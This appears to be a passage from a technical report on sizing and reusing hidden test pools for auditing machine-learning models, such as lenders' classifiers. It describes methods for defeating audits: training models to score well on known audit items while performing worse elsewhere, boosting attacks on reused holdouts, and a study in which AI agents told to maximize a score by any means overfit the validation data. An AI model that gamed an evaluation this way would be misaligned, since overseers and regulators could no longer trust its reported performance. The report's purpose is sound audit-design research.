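Whoever runs the model needs the inputs. If the lender gave the auditor a copy of its classifier, the auditor could run it without showing the lender the test cases. Owners of valuable models rarely agree to this. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving a readable copy of a leading model's weights to keep a benchmark private. Auditors usually send the items through the owner's interface instead, so the owner receives them in plain text. The auditor can withhold the labels, but this gives little protection if the owner can work out the answers.

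Zero-knowledge audits, which rely on the same kind of proof as FairZK, hide the model from the auditor rather than the test items from the model's owner. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps. The owner first publishes a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the weights and training data. Someone else then specifies a calculation, such as the model's accuracy on a stated dataset. The owner does the calculation and publishes the result with a proof that it used the committed model. The owner needs the dataset to do this, so it sees every item. In *Confidential Guardian* (2025), which checks whether a model's stated confidence matches its results, the owner also commits to the test data.

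Exposure need not spoil the audit in which it happens. If the owner commits to the model first and the auditor draws the items afterwards, the owner can't have fitted the model to them. Luck and colleagues prove that an audit in this order is secure, provided the sample is large enough. Each item is then good for one audit. They give auditors three options after that: gather fresh data regularly, use cryptography to hide the items during the audit, or keep auditing on data from the model's users. (Hidden items can serve again, but reusing them has costs of its own.)

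*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) uses data from the model's users. The auditor receives commitments to users' queries and to the answers they got, and later makes the owner prove that a sample of those answers came from the certified model. Deployment therefore keeps supplying new items, but they arrive without true outcomes, so they suit an audit of selection rates much better than an audit of accuracy.

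### What an owner can do with known items

Luck and colleagues trained models to do well on an audit set the model's owner already knew and to behave differently elsewhere. One model was more than 99% accurate on the audit set and less than 30% accurate on fresh data from the same population. In another case, the gap in selection rates between men and women was close to zero on the audit set and close to 100 percentage points on other data. Common statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data did not reveal the manipulation, which also worked when the owner knew only part of the audit set.

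These extreme results come from decision trees, which memorize easily. A neural network trained on employment data showed a smaller difference, with 89% accuracy on the audit set and 70% on held-out data, but that would still be enough to pass many audits. Luck and colleagues judged six of nine published schemes for cryptographic audits to be at least partly vulnerable. The cryptography in those schemes is sound, but it certifies only how the model performs on one particular dataset.

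Test items can also reach training data without anyone planning to cheat. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models (language models before any fine-tuning) on 20 public benchmarks. The researchers let each model keep writing after it had answered a question, and counted another test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer, neither of which was in its input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval (programming problems) and 85% of OpenBookQA (multiple-choice questions). DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

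Counting the leaked items as wrong lowered ERNIE's average score by 16.6 points, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell by 1.5 points. Each drop is an upper limit on how much the known leaks inflated the model's score, because the model might have answered some of those items correctly without the leak.

Tests that a model isn't supposed to see also show signs of leakage. On a benchmark of computer tasks with hidden grading rules, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated what appeared to be hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so in 1. An automated judge counted these cases, so the counts are less certain than the exact matches.

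The 20 benchmarks are public and may have entered the training data by accident, so the results don't show that owners train on items from private audits. But an auditor usually can't inspect the training data, and the difference between ERNIE and DeepSeek suggests that owners vary a great deal, so it seems safest to count every exposed item as used up.

### The capacity of a pool

If every audit uses new items, the group that runs out first limits the number of audits. Let N_g be the number of items the pool holds from group g, and n_g the number that one audit needs from it. The number of audits is then

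K = the smallest value of N_g/n_g over all groups, rounded down.

An accuracy audit treats the whole population as one group. For the pool of 60,000 and the item counts worked out earlier, the formula gives:

| Audit | Items needed | Items held | Audits | Fresh items per year, if quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy to within 1 point | 3,458 | 60,000 | 17 | 13,832 |
| 5-point gap, equal groups | 683 per group | 30,000 per group | 43 | 5,464 |
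| 5-point gap, one group 7% of the pool | 683 per group | 4,200 in the smaller group | 6 | 5,464 |
| 30 cells of equal size | 1,375 per cell | 2,000 per cell | 1 | 165,000 |

With quarterly audits, the pool would last a little over four years for accuracy but only 18 months for the gap involving the 7% group. Those gap audits use 2,732 items a year from the smaller group. To replace them, an auditor who can't select people by group would have to collect about 39,000 items a year.

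The pool supports fewer audits when the items an audit needs are rare. If the auditor compares true positive rates and the base rate is 10%, the pool supports four audits instead of 43. If one group makes up 7% of the pool, even one audit with equal groups is impossible, because it needs 6,830 items from each group and the smaller group has only 4,200. The 30-cell audit is also impossible if the pool is a random draw and the rarest cell holds 0.5% of it, or 300 items.

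The pool can support nine audits for the 7% group, rather than six, if each audit uses more items from the larger group. Six audits with equal groups would leave more than 51,000 of the larger group's items unused. Equal groups make sense when the auditor still has to pay for each label, but these labels already exist. Each of the nine audits would take 6,023 items in the pool's natural proportions, including only about 422 from the smaller group. Ten audits would use every item in the pool, and each would fall just short of 80% power.

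The count also depends on whether the audited companies share items with each other. A regulator might audit ten lenders every quarter from the same pool. If the lenders don't share items, the pool supports 17 accuracy audits of each lender, because an item that one lender has seen is still new to the others. If they do share items, the pool supports 17 audits in total and would last about five months at 40 audits a year.

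Stricter guarantees further reduce the number of audits the pool can support. Luck and colleagues suggest 10,000 items for an accuracy audit, or 40,000 for a tighter one. With 10,000, the audit has at most a 0.1% chance of failing a model whose error rate is within the limit, and at most a 0.1% chance of passing one that is more than 4 points over it. The pool supports six such audits, or one of the tighter kind. For gaps in selection rates, the strength of their guarantee depends on the size of the smaller group. By their formula, ruling out a gap more than 8 points over the limit, with the same 0.1% chance of a mistake, takes about 10,400 people from that group.

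### Draws that overlap

The formula assumes that the auditor sets used items aside. Several auditors might instead share a pool without a common record, or one auditor might draw at random from the full pool each time. A given item escapes one draw of n items from a pool of N with probability 1 − n/N, and it escapes k independent draws with that probability to the power of k. The share of the next draw that the owner has already seen is therefore, on average,

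s = 1 − (1 − n/N)^k.

If the model's accuracy is b points higher on seen items than on new ones, the measured accuracy is too high by s × b. The value of b is rarely known, so the table uses gains of 5 and 10 points. A 90% accurate model can gain at most 10 points, because it would then get every seen item right.

| Earlier audits of 3,458 items | Share of next draw already seen | Inflation, 5-point gain | Inflation, 10-point gain |
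|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |
| 2 | 11% | 0.6 points | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 26% | 1.3 points | 2.6 points |
| 10 | 45% | 2.2 points | 4.5 points |
| 17 | 64% | 3.2 points | 6.4 points |

With a 10-point gain, this bias is larger than the audit's 1-point margin of error by the third audit. By the eleventh, a model with a true accuracy of 85% that has memorized every exposed item would score about 91.7% on average. That is above the 90.8% needed in a 3,458-item audit to show that accuracy exceeds 90%.

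Overlap is more misleading in a fairness audit, because a rare group's items are exposed much sooner. Suppose each audit draws 683 people from both groups, and group B is 7% of the pool. Each draw takes 16% of group B's items but only 1.2% of group A's. If the model's true accuracies are 90% for group A and 85% for group B, and it gets every seen item right, two earlier audits are enough to shrink the measured gap from 5 points to 0.8. *After five, the model appears to be about 3 points more accurate for group B.*

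Keeping a record of used items prevents overlap between audits until the pool runs out. An auditor who discovers overlap only after drawing a sample can drop the items already used, but the estimate will be less precise. On the eleventh accuracy audit, this would leave about 1,910 new items in the sample and raise the margin of error from 1 point to 1.3.

### Help from the owner

Owners usually have more money and computing power than auditors, so they could do some of the work. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how much of this work an auditor can hand over to an owner it doesn't trust. The owner claims a rate, such as a 10% error rate. The auditor must accept the claim if the true rate is within a small tolerance of it and reject the claim if the true rate is outside a larger tolerance. In between, either verdict is acceptable.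 The difference between the two tolerances is the tolerance gap, g.

In the simplest version, the owner freezes the model before the auditor draws real items and sends them to the owner. The owner runs the model on every item, judges each output, and returns the results. The auditor checks that the average fits the claim, then evaluates a few randomly chosen items to see whether the owner reported them honestly. To shift the average by g/4, the owner must falsify at least a share g/4 of the results, so each check has at least that chance of catching a lie. The auditor therefore needs only on the order of 1/g checks, whereas estimating the rate without the owner's help takes on the order of 1/g² evaluations.

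The last two columns show the numbers the bounds give for a claimed error rate of 10%, a smaller tolerance of zero and at most a 5% chance of either mistake. The first column of counts is for an ordinary test without help.

| Tolerance gap | Items in an ordinary test | Items drawn, with the owner's help | Auditor's own evaluations, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 553 | 14,023 | 294 |
| 1 point | 12,159 | 350,563 | 1,474 |

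For a 5-point tolerance gap, this is a poor trade-off because the auditor does about half as many evaluations but exposes 25 times as many items. For a 1-point gap, the auditor does only an eighth of the evaluations, which could matter a lot if each one takes an expert's time, but the audit needs almost six times as many items as the pool contains.

Couteau and colleagues chose simple bounds rather than tight ones, and a more careful analysis could probably lower the item counts. But they prove that the number of fresh items must grow as 1/g². Suppose there are two populations of loan applicants. The classifier treats people identically in both and is wrong only about those with short credit histories, who make up 10% of the first population and 20% of the second. The lender serves the second but claims the error rate of the first. It can report every result truthfully, so checking its answers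 won't expose the false claim. The auditor can detect it only from the share of people with short credit histories in its own sample, which must be large enough to tell 10% from 20% despite chance variation.

The proof holds however many questions the auditor asks and however much data the owner has. It shows how fast the requirement grows, but gives only a weak minimum for a particular audit. With a 5-point tolerance gap and rates between 10% and 90%, it guarantees only that the auditor needs at least 15 items. It doesn't cover rates very close to 0% or 100%. If the owner claims that the model makes no errors, on the order of 1/g items are enough, as in the 299-item audit that requires a perfect score.

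Help from the owner can therefore reduce the labels and computing time an auditor needs, but it can't make a pool of real items last longer. It also requires the owner and auditor to judge outputs in nearly the same way. If they disagree on 2% of items, Couteau and colleagues' protocol for such disagreements works only for tolerance gaps above 4 points.

### Items generated from a public seed

The limit on fresh items does not apply if a computer program generates the items from a random number, called a seed. The same seed always produces the same items, so the auditor can specify a sample of 14,023 items with one short seed instead of collecting them. The owner generates and evaluates all 14,023, and the auditor generates only the 294 items to check. The trick with two populations no longer works, because the seed determines the mix of items and the auditor can recreate any item the owner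 reports on.

The seed has to come from an event neither side controls, such as a lottery draw, after the owner has fixed the model and both sides have fixed the generator and the scoring rules. The owner then can't know the items in advance. Afterwards the set can be public, and any number of auditors can check the owner's results on it. Testing ten criteria chosen beforehand at once raises the size of the set only from 14,023 to 21,391 items. The next model needs a new draw, but that takes the auditor almost no effort, so a pool of generated items never runs out.

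In exchange, the result describes the model's performance on generated cases. Couteau and colleagues measure the difference from real cases by the total variation distance τ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any event. Overall accuracy on real cases can differ from accuracy on generated ones by at most τ. For a group that makes up a share β of the generated cases, they give a limit of

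2τ/(β − τ).

If τ is 1 point and the group is 7% of cases, the limit is 33 points. This limit is loose, but errors of 14 points are possible. One percent of all cases is a seventh of the group, and if the generator makes those cases easy when the real ones are hard, the group's measured accuracy will be 14 points too high. For true positive rates with a base rate of 10%, the relevant cases are only 0.7% of the total, and the formula gives no limit. Synthetic data also tends to represent minorities poorly, so its distance from the real data may be greatest for the groups that matter most in a fairness audit.

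Generated items also need correct labels. A program that writes arithmetic problems can supply the answers, but an invented loan applicant has no real repayment outcome. The generator has to assign one, so the audit measures how well the lender's classifier agrees with the generator. A model owner who knows the generator can also train on any number of its cases, which may improve the model's score on them without improving its decisions about real people.

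Auditors therefore still need real cases to check the generator, and Couteau and colleagues warn that it may take a large sample to show that two distributions are close. But the auditor doesn't have to show those cases to the owner, and one check could support many audits until the population changes.

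## Can hidden items be reused, and at what cost?

If the lender's auditor can run the classifier without showing the lender any items, the auditor can reuse the same pool. But the lender still learns the results, which contain information about the items. Adaptive reuse means testing a new model on hidden items after its developer has learned earlier results from them.

A deliberate attack makes the leak easy to see. Suppose the pool has 4,000 hidden items and the lender submits 400 classifiers that guess at random. Each one scrambles an applicant's data into a yes or a no, so it always gives the same applicant the same answer. Every classifier has a true accuracy of 50%, but about half will score slightly higher on the pool. The lender keeps those, which average about 50.6%, and combines them into a new classifier by majority vote. The vote adds up their small advantages, so the new classifier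 will score about 57% on the pool, but its accuracy on new applicants will still be 50%.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) call this a boosting attack and show that the inflation grows roughly as √(k/n) for k submissions and n items. The lender never sees an item and only needs to know whether each classifier scored above 50%. Reporting pass or fail instead of a score therefore doesn't stop the attack unless the auditor also limits the number of tests.

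Honest developers can cause the same problem. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), a simulated analyst had 10,000 hidden items with 10,000 attributes each, all of them random noise. The analyst followed what looks like careful practice, keeping only attributes that were correlated with the label in both the training data and the hidden items, then building a classifier from the best 500. The classifier scored over 63% on the hidden items, although its true accuracy was 50%.

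### What each released result costs

Renggli and colleagues calculated how many items a test set needs for safe reuse. They start from the one-sided Hoeffding bound, under which a single test needs ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) items to have a probability of at most δ that its error exceeds ε.

If the developer learns nothing from the tests, none of the H models depends on the hidden items. A Bonferroni correction is then enough, with δ/H for each test, and the requirement becomes

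n = ln(H/δ)/(2ε²).

If the developer learns after each test whether the model passed, the next model can depend on all the results so far. There are two possible second models, four possible third models, and so on, which makes fewer than 2^H possible models over H tests. The auditor can't know which of them the developer will submit, but can choose a pool large enough to be accurate for all of them at once:

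n = ln(2^H/δ)/(2ε²) = (H ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2ε²).

It doesn't matter how cunning the developer is, as long as the results are the developer's only source of information about the items. For a 1-point error and 99.99% reliability, the formulas give these numbers:

| Tests | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46,000 |
| 32, results withheld from the developer | 63,000 |
| 32, pass or fail released each time | 157,000 |
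| 32, new items for each test | about 2 million |

Each additional released result raises the number of items needed by ln 2/(2ε²), or about 3,470. Doubling the number of withheld results raises it by the same amount. Even if every result is released, reusing one set takes far fewer items than collecting a new set for each test.

Under the formula, the more possible values a report has, the more it wears out the test set. A score rounded to a whole percentage point has 101 possible values, so it causes nearly seven times as much wear as a pass-or-fail result. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) describes a system that tracks this wear. The system returns one of five signals about how far a model has overfitted, and prompts the developer for a new test set when it can no longer guarantee its answers.

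An auditor who follows one model through small updates needs fewer items. If a new version changes at most 10% of the old version's predictions, most items cannot affect the difference in accuracy between them. For 32 released comparisons of this kind, the method of Renggli and colleagues requires about 67,000 items instead of 642,000. Only the items on which the two versions disagree need labels, about 2,200 per update. But small losses can add up over many updates, so the auditor should also compare each version with the original.

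### How many tests a pool allows

Usually the pool already exists and the auditor wants to know how long it will last. Solving the formula for H gives the number of results that the auditor can release:

H = (2nε² − ln(1/δ))/ln 2, rounded down.

If the auditor withholds the results, the limit is δe^(2nε²) instead. At 99.99% reliability, the limits are:

| Items | Error tolerance | Tests, results released | Tests, results withheld |
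|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1 point | 4 | 16 |
| 60,000 | 2 points | 55 | no practical limit |
| 20,000 | 2 points | 9 | 888 |
| 2,000 | 2 points | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 5 points | 1 | 2 |

A pool of 20,000 items therefore lasts just over two years of quarterly audits if the lender learns each result. A subgroup of 2,000 items within that pool is too small for even one test at the same tolerance. If the auditor also reports that subgroup's results, the subgroup's size determines how soon the guarantee fails.

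The 99.99% confidence level is much stricter than the 95% that most audits use. At 95%, an audit can release 18 results from the 20,000 items, and 10 from the subgroup at a tolerance of 5 points. Hoeffding's bound is also loose for accurate models, so the true limits are higher.

For a gap between two independently sampled groups, the auditor can replace n in the formula for H with 1/(1/n_A + 1/n_B). In the lender's pool of 60,000, a group that makes up 7% has 4,200 items, and the replacement value is about 3,900. The auditor could then release 14 results about whether the gap exceeds some limit, each with a tolerance of 5 points. If the auditor used each item only once, the pool would allow two such tests at the same reliability.

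Several lenders may also share a pool of hidden items. If ten lenders keep their results to themselves, a pool of 20,000 items at a tolerance of 2 points allows six released results per lender, or 60 in all. If the lenders tell each other their results, the pool allows only nine in total, because any model can then depend on all of them.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to answer many more questions from the same hidden items. Their procedure, Thresholdout, compares a model's accuracy on the developer's own data with its accuracy on the hidden items. If the difference is within a threshold, Thresholdout returns the developer's own figure, so the developer learns only that this figure was about right. If the difference is larger, Thresholdout returns the hidden accuracy with random noise added and deducts one from an overfitting budget. When the budget is gone,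 it stops answering. It also adds noise to the threshold, so that no single hidden item has much influence on any answer.

In the noise experiment, Thresholdout used a threshold of 4 points and prevented the overfitting. Its reported accuracy could still be off by up to 4 points, because it returns the developer's figure whenever that figure is within 4 points of the accuracy on the hidden items.

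The approach suits audits in one respect, because the comparison figure does not have to come from training data. An auditor could start from the accuracy the lender claims and use the hidden items to confirm or correct it.

However, the paper's formula for the proven guarantee requires about 4.8 million items to answer 32 questions to within 5 points with 95% confidence, even with an overfitting budget of one. Releasing 32 pass-or-fail results at the same tolerance and confidence requires about 5,000. The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires. Thresholdout becomes worth considering when there are thousands of questions, and few auditors will ask that many.

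### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder method for competitions in which participants submit many models and a leaderboard shows each participant's best score. The Ladder releases a new score only if the model beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best.

This blocks most of the leak. In the boosting attack, the lender could use about 200 of the 400 random classifiers because it knew which ones had scored above 50%. If it is told only when a classifier beats the best score so far, it will learn of six or seven on average, even if any improvement counts, and a vote among so few raises the score very little.

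The proof again counts possible histories, each consisting of when the improvements happened and what the scores were. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so with a margin of 5 points there can be at most about 20 improvements, however many models the participant submits. The number of submissions therefore has little effect on the number of items needed. With that margin and a further 5 points of sampling error, the bound requires about 40,000 items for 100 submissions and 61,000 for 10,000.

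A fixed margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that requires an improvement of more than one standard error of the difference between the two models. They tried it on 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a photo-rating contest on the competition website Kaggle. The final ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, so the restriction put contestants at little disadvantage.

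The Ladder relies on each participant having one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. The Ladder also protects only the best score so far. If the lender's new model is worse than its old one, the Ladder repeats the old score, so a regulator can't use it to decide whether to approve the new model.

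### What happens without a correction

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) studied approvals of this kind in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. The team included researchers from the US Food and Drug Administration, which is interested in letting medical device makers update their machine-learning software while keeping it safe and effective. Good test data are hard to collect in medicine, so the team looked for safe ways to test many updates on the same items. In their simulations, the auditor released only whether each update was approved.

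The first study had 100 test items and 50 proposed updates. The original model was already the best possible one, so every update made it worse. The simulated developer changed the weight on an irrelevant variable and, after each approval, kept changing it in the same direction. An auditor who tested each update at the 10% significance level, with no correction for reuse, approved at least one worse model in 75% of 400 runs. By the end, this auditor had concluded on average that the c statistic had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025. All the corrected procedures kept the chance of approving a worse model to about 10%.

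Corrections also block good updates. The standard one, a Bonferroni correction, accounts for every model the developer could have submitted, which is 32,767 models for 15 tests. At an overall significance level of 10%, each update must pass at a level of about 0.0003%. Most of those models will never exist, so Feng and colleagues looked for ways to allocate less of the 10% to them.

After an update is approved, the simplest procedure passes that update's share of the significance level on to later tests. The second also uses the fact that successive versions of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so testing several of them carries less risk than testing unrelated models. The third has the developer describe planned updates in advance, and gains statistical power when the actual updates resemble them.

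The second study compared these procedures with the Bonferroni correction, using 800 test items and 15 tests. The developer in this study was honest and refitted the model as new data arrived, so most updates were real improvements.

| Procedure | Average number of updates approved |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni correction | 2 |
| Passing on the significance level | 4.5 |
| Also using similarity between versions | 5 |
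| Also using a plan fixed in advance | 5.5 |

The last procedure's final model had an average c statistic of 0.80, compared with 0.75 under the Bonferroni correction. In a further test on 500 intensive-care admissions, the procedures ranked in the same order, but the differences were smaller. The gains are worthwhile because they need no extra items, but the best procedure still approved only about a third of what the developer could have submitted.

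### Evidence from reused benchmarks

Machine-learning researchers have reused public test sets for years without any of these corrections, with less overfitting than the theory would suggest. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared public leaderboards with final rankings on separate data in more than 100 Kaggle competitions. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026). Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily reused image collections. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but the ranking of models hardly changed. A difference between the old and new images seems to explain most of the drop.

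Reuse may have done so little harm for several reasons. Models trained for the same task make similar mistakes, so testing a hundred of them may be more like testing ten. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder. Bertran and colleagues argue that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room for information about particular test items.

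The researchers tested this with AI agents that developed models for eight tasks. Agents that learned only whether each model beat the previous best did as well as agents that received full scores. A fresh agent given a description of at most 32 tokens (word fragments) matched or came close to the original agent's result at 38 of 41 stages. But when the researchers gave agents direct access to the validation items and told them to maximize the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data at 38 of 102 stages. Fresh agents couldn't reproduce any of those 38 inflated results from a short description.

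Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of a common shortcut, using the test set to choose hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are the settings that control training, such as the learning rate, and developers are supposed to choose them without looking at the test set. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run, they tried 30 settings and compared the test accuracy of the setting that scored best on the test set with that of the setting that scored best on separate validation data.

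| Benchmark | Average inflation, by type of model |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.1 to 0.2 points |
| MNIST-1D (a small artificial task) | 0.7 to 1.6 points |
| MRPC (recognizing paraphrases) | 1.0 to 1.6 points |

The inflation was usually smaller than the variation between runs, and the best model stayed the same on every benchmark. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs there was no inflation, almost always because both methods selected the same setting.

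An unchanged ranking is reassuring for someone who wants to know which model is best, but it doesn't show what an auditor usually needs to know, such as whether accuracy exceeds 90% or a gap exceeds 5 points. Inflation of 1.5 points could push a model's score over a threshold. Inflation would also matter more for small groups, because chance differences between models are larger on fewer items.

The experiment was also narrow, as Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge. They chose settings at random, so no choice depended on earlier test results, and each run covered a single search. A developer who learns from each result, or many developers who share a test set for years, could inflate scores more than this experiment did.

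A developer can avoid this problem by choosing a model on one set of items and scoring it on another. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, recommend a version of this for prompts, in which the developer finishes the search, freezes a shortlist and evaluates it on items not used in the search.

### Reports with many criteria

Most of this experience comes from benchmarks with a single score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that the Ladder's protection can fail when a benchmark reports several scores. The Ladder protects a single score by releasing information only when a submission sets a new record. But users can weight several scores as they like, and a model may be the best under one weighting even if it is mediocre under the others. Many more submissions can therefore set a record under some weighting,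 and the developer learns something about the hidden items from each record.

Suppose a model has error rates of 10% and 90% on two tasks. A second model with 40% on both is better than the first if the tasks count equally, and a third with 90% and 10% is better than both if only the second task counts, so all three are records. The number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

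Allouah and Duchi prove that the number of items required for k submissions grows in proportion to log k when the number of criteria is fixed. Once there are about log k criteria and users may weight them in any way, it grows in proportion to √k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten. The result covers the worst possible developer and gives only the growth rate, so an auditor can't use it to size a particular pool.

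They also attacked four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. The attacker picked two models with different strengths and submitted thousands of "routers", each of which assigned every question at random to one of the two models. The attacker then combined the routers that had scored well into a final router by majority vote. With single-score feedback, the attacker was told only when a router's average score beat the previous best. With the richer feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on each criterion unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

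| Benchmark | Error in best score, single score | Error in best score, several scores | False winners, single score | False winners, several scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 points | 6.4 points | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 points | 10.5 points | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 points | 4.6 points | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 3.5 points | 11.9 points | 61% | 100% |

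The errors are 90th percentiles over 250 trials, so a tenth of trials had larger errors. A false winner is a final router that came first on the reused items but not on held-out ones. On HELM Capabilities, requiring each new result to be better by a margin of half a point reduced the share of false winners to 67% with several scores and 8% with one.

The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the other benchmarks, far more than any auditor would accept. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

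The paper doesn't discuss demographic groups, so applying its result to fairness audits is an inference. The inference seems reasonable, because a report of accuracy for each group has the same structure as a report of scores for each task. A reader can use the group accuracies to calculate a model's accuracy for any mix of groups, such as the applicants in a particular city, and that is a weighted average of the kind the paper's theorem covers. If readers only compare models on one group at a time, the √k growth requires about as many groups as submissions. The theorem doesn't directly cover gaps between groups.

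The simpler count from ease.ml/ci also suggests caution, because a report that gives a pass or fail for each of 30 cells has 2^30 possible outcomes and can leak as much as 30 single pass-or-fail results. A pool of 20,000 items allows nine released results at a tolerance of 2 points, so after one such report it could not guarantee that tolerance for the next audit.

### Choosing how to reuse a pool

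The auditor should decide how many tests the pool will support before running any, because every formula in this section requires a limit fixed in advance. Limiting the number of passes or improvements also helps. With 5,000 items, 50 tests and 95% confidence, releasing a result after every test gives a margin of error of about 6.2 points. If the auditor reports only whether each model beats the previous best, and stops after seven improvements, the margin is at most 4.7 points under the bound in Bertran and colleagues.

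Within that limit, the auditor should give the lender only the detail the audit's purpose requires. A single overall pass or fail reveals the least about the hidden items, and the experiments with AI agents suggest that developers can still make progress with feedback that brief. But a lender that fails because of one group can fairly ask which group. The auditor can tell it, and should then count that answer toward the limit.

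In the example of 20,000 items, withholding results allows 888 tests instead of nine. An auditor monitoring a model for a regulator can do this if the lender doesn't need to be told anything until the pool is finished. The regulator can't act on each result in the meantime, because a lender ordered to withdraw a model would learn that the model had failed.

Renggli and colleagues propose a compromise: the auditor releases every result but retires the pool as soon as a model passes. Until then, every result the lender has seen is a "fail". Because only one history is possible at each step, the auditor can use the formula for withheld results, which requires fewer items. The lender could fail hundreds of times on the 20,000 items without weakening the guarantee on its eventual pass. This approach suits a standard that is hard to meet. If most models pass at the first attempt, the auditor will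 need a new pool almost every time, which is no better than using each item once.

The auditor can give a retired pool to the lender for developing the next model. If other lenders' audits still depend on those items, the auditor has to keep them hidden until those audits are finished.
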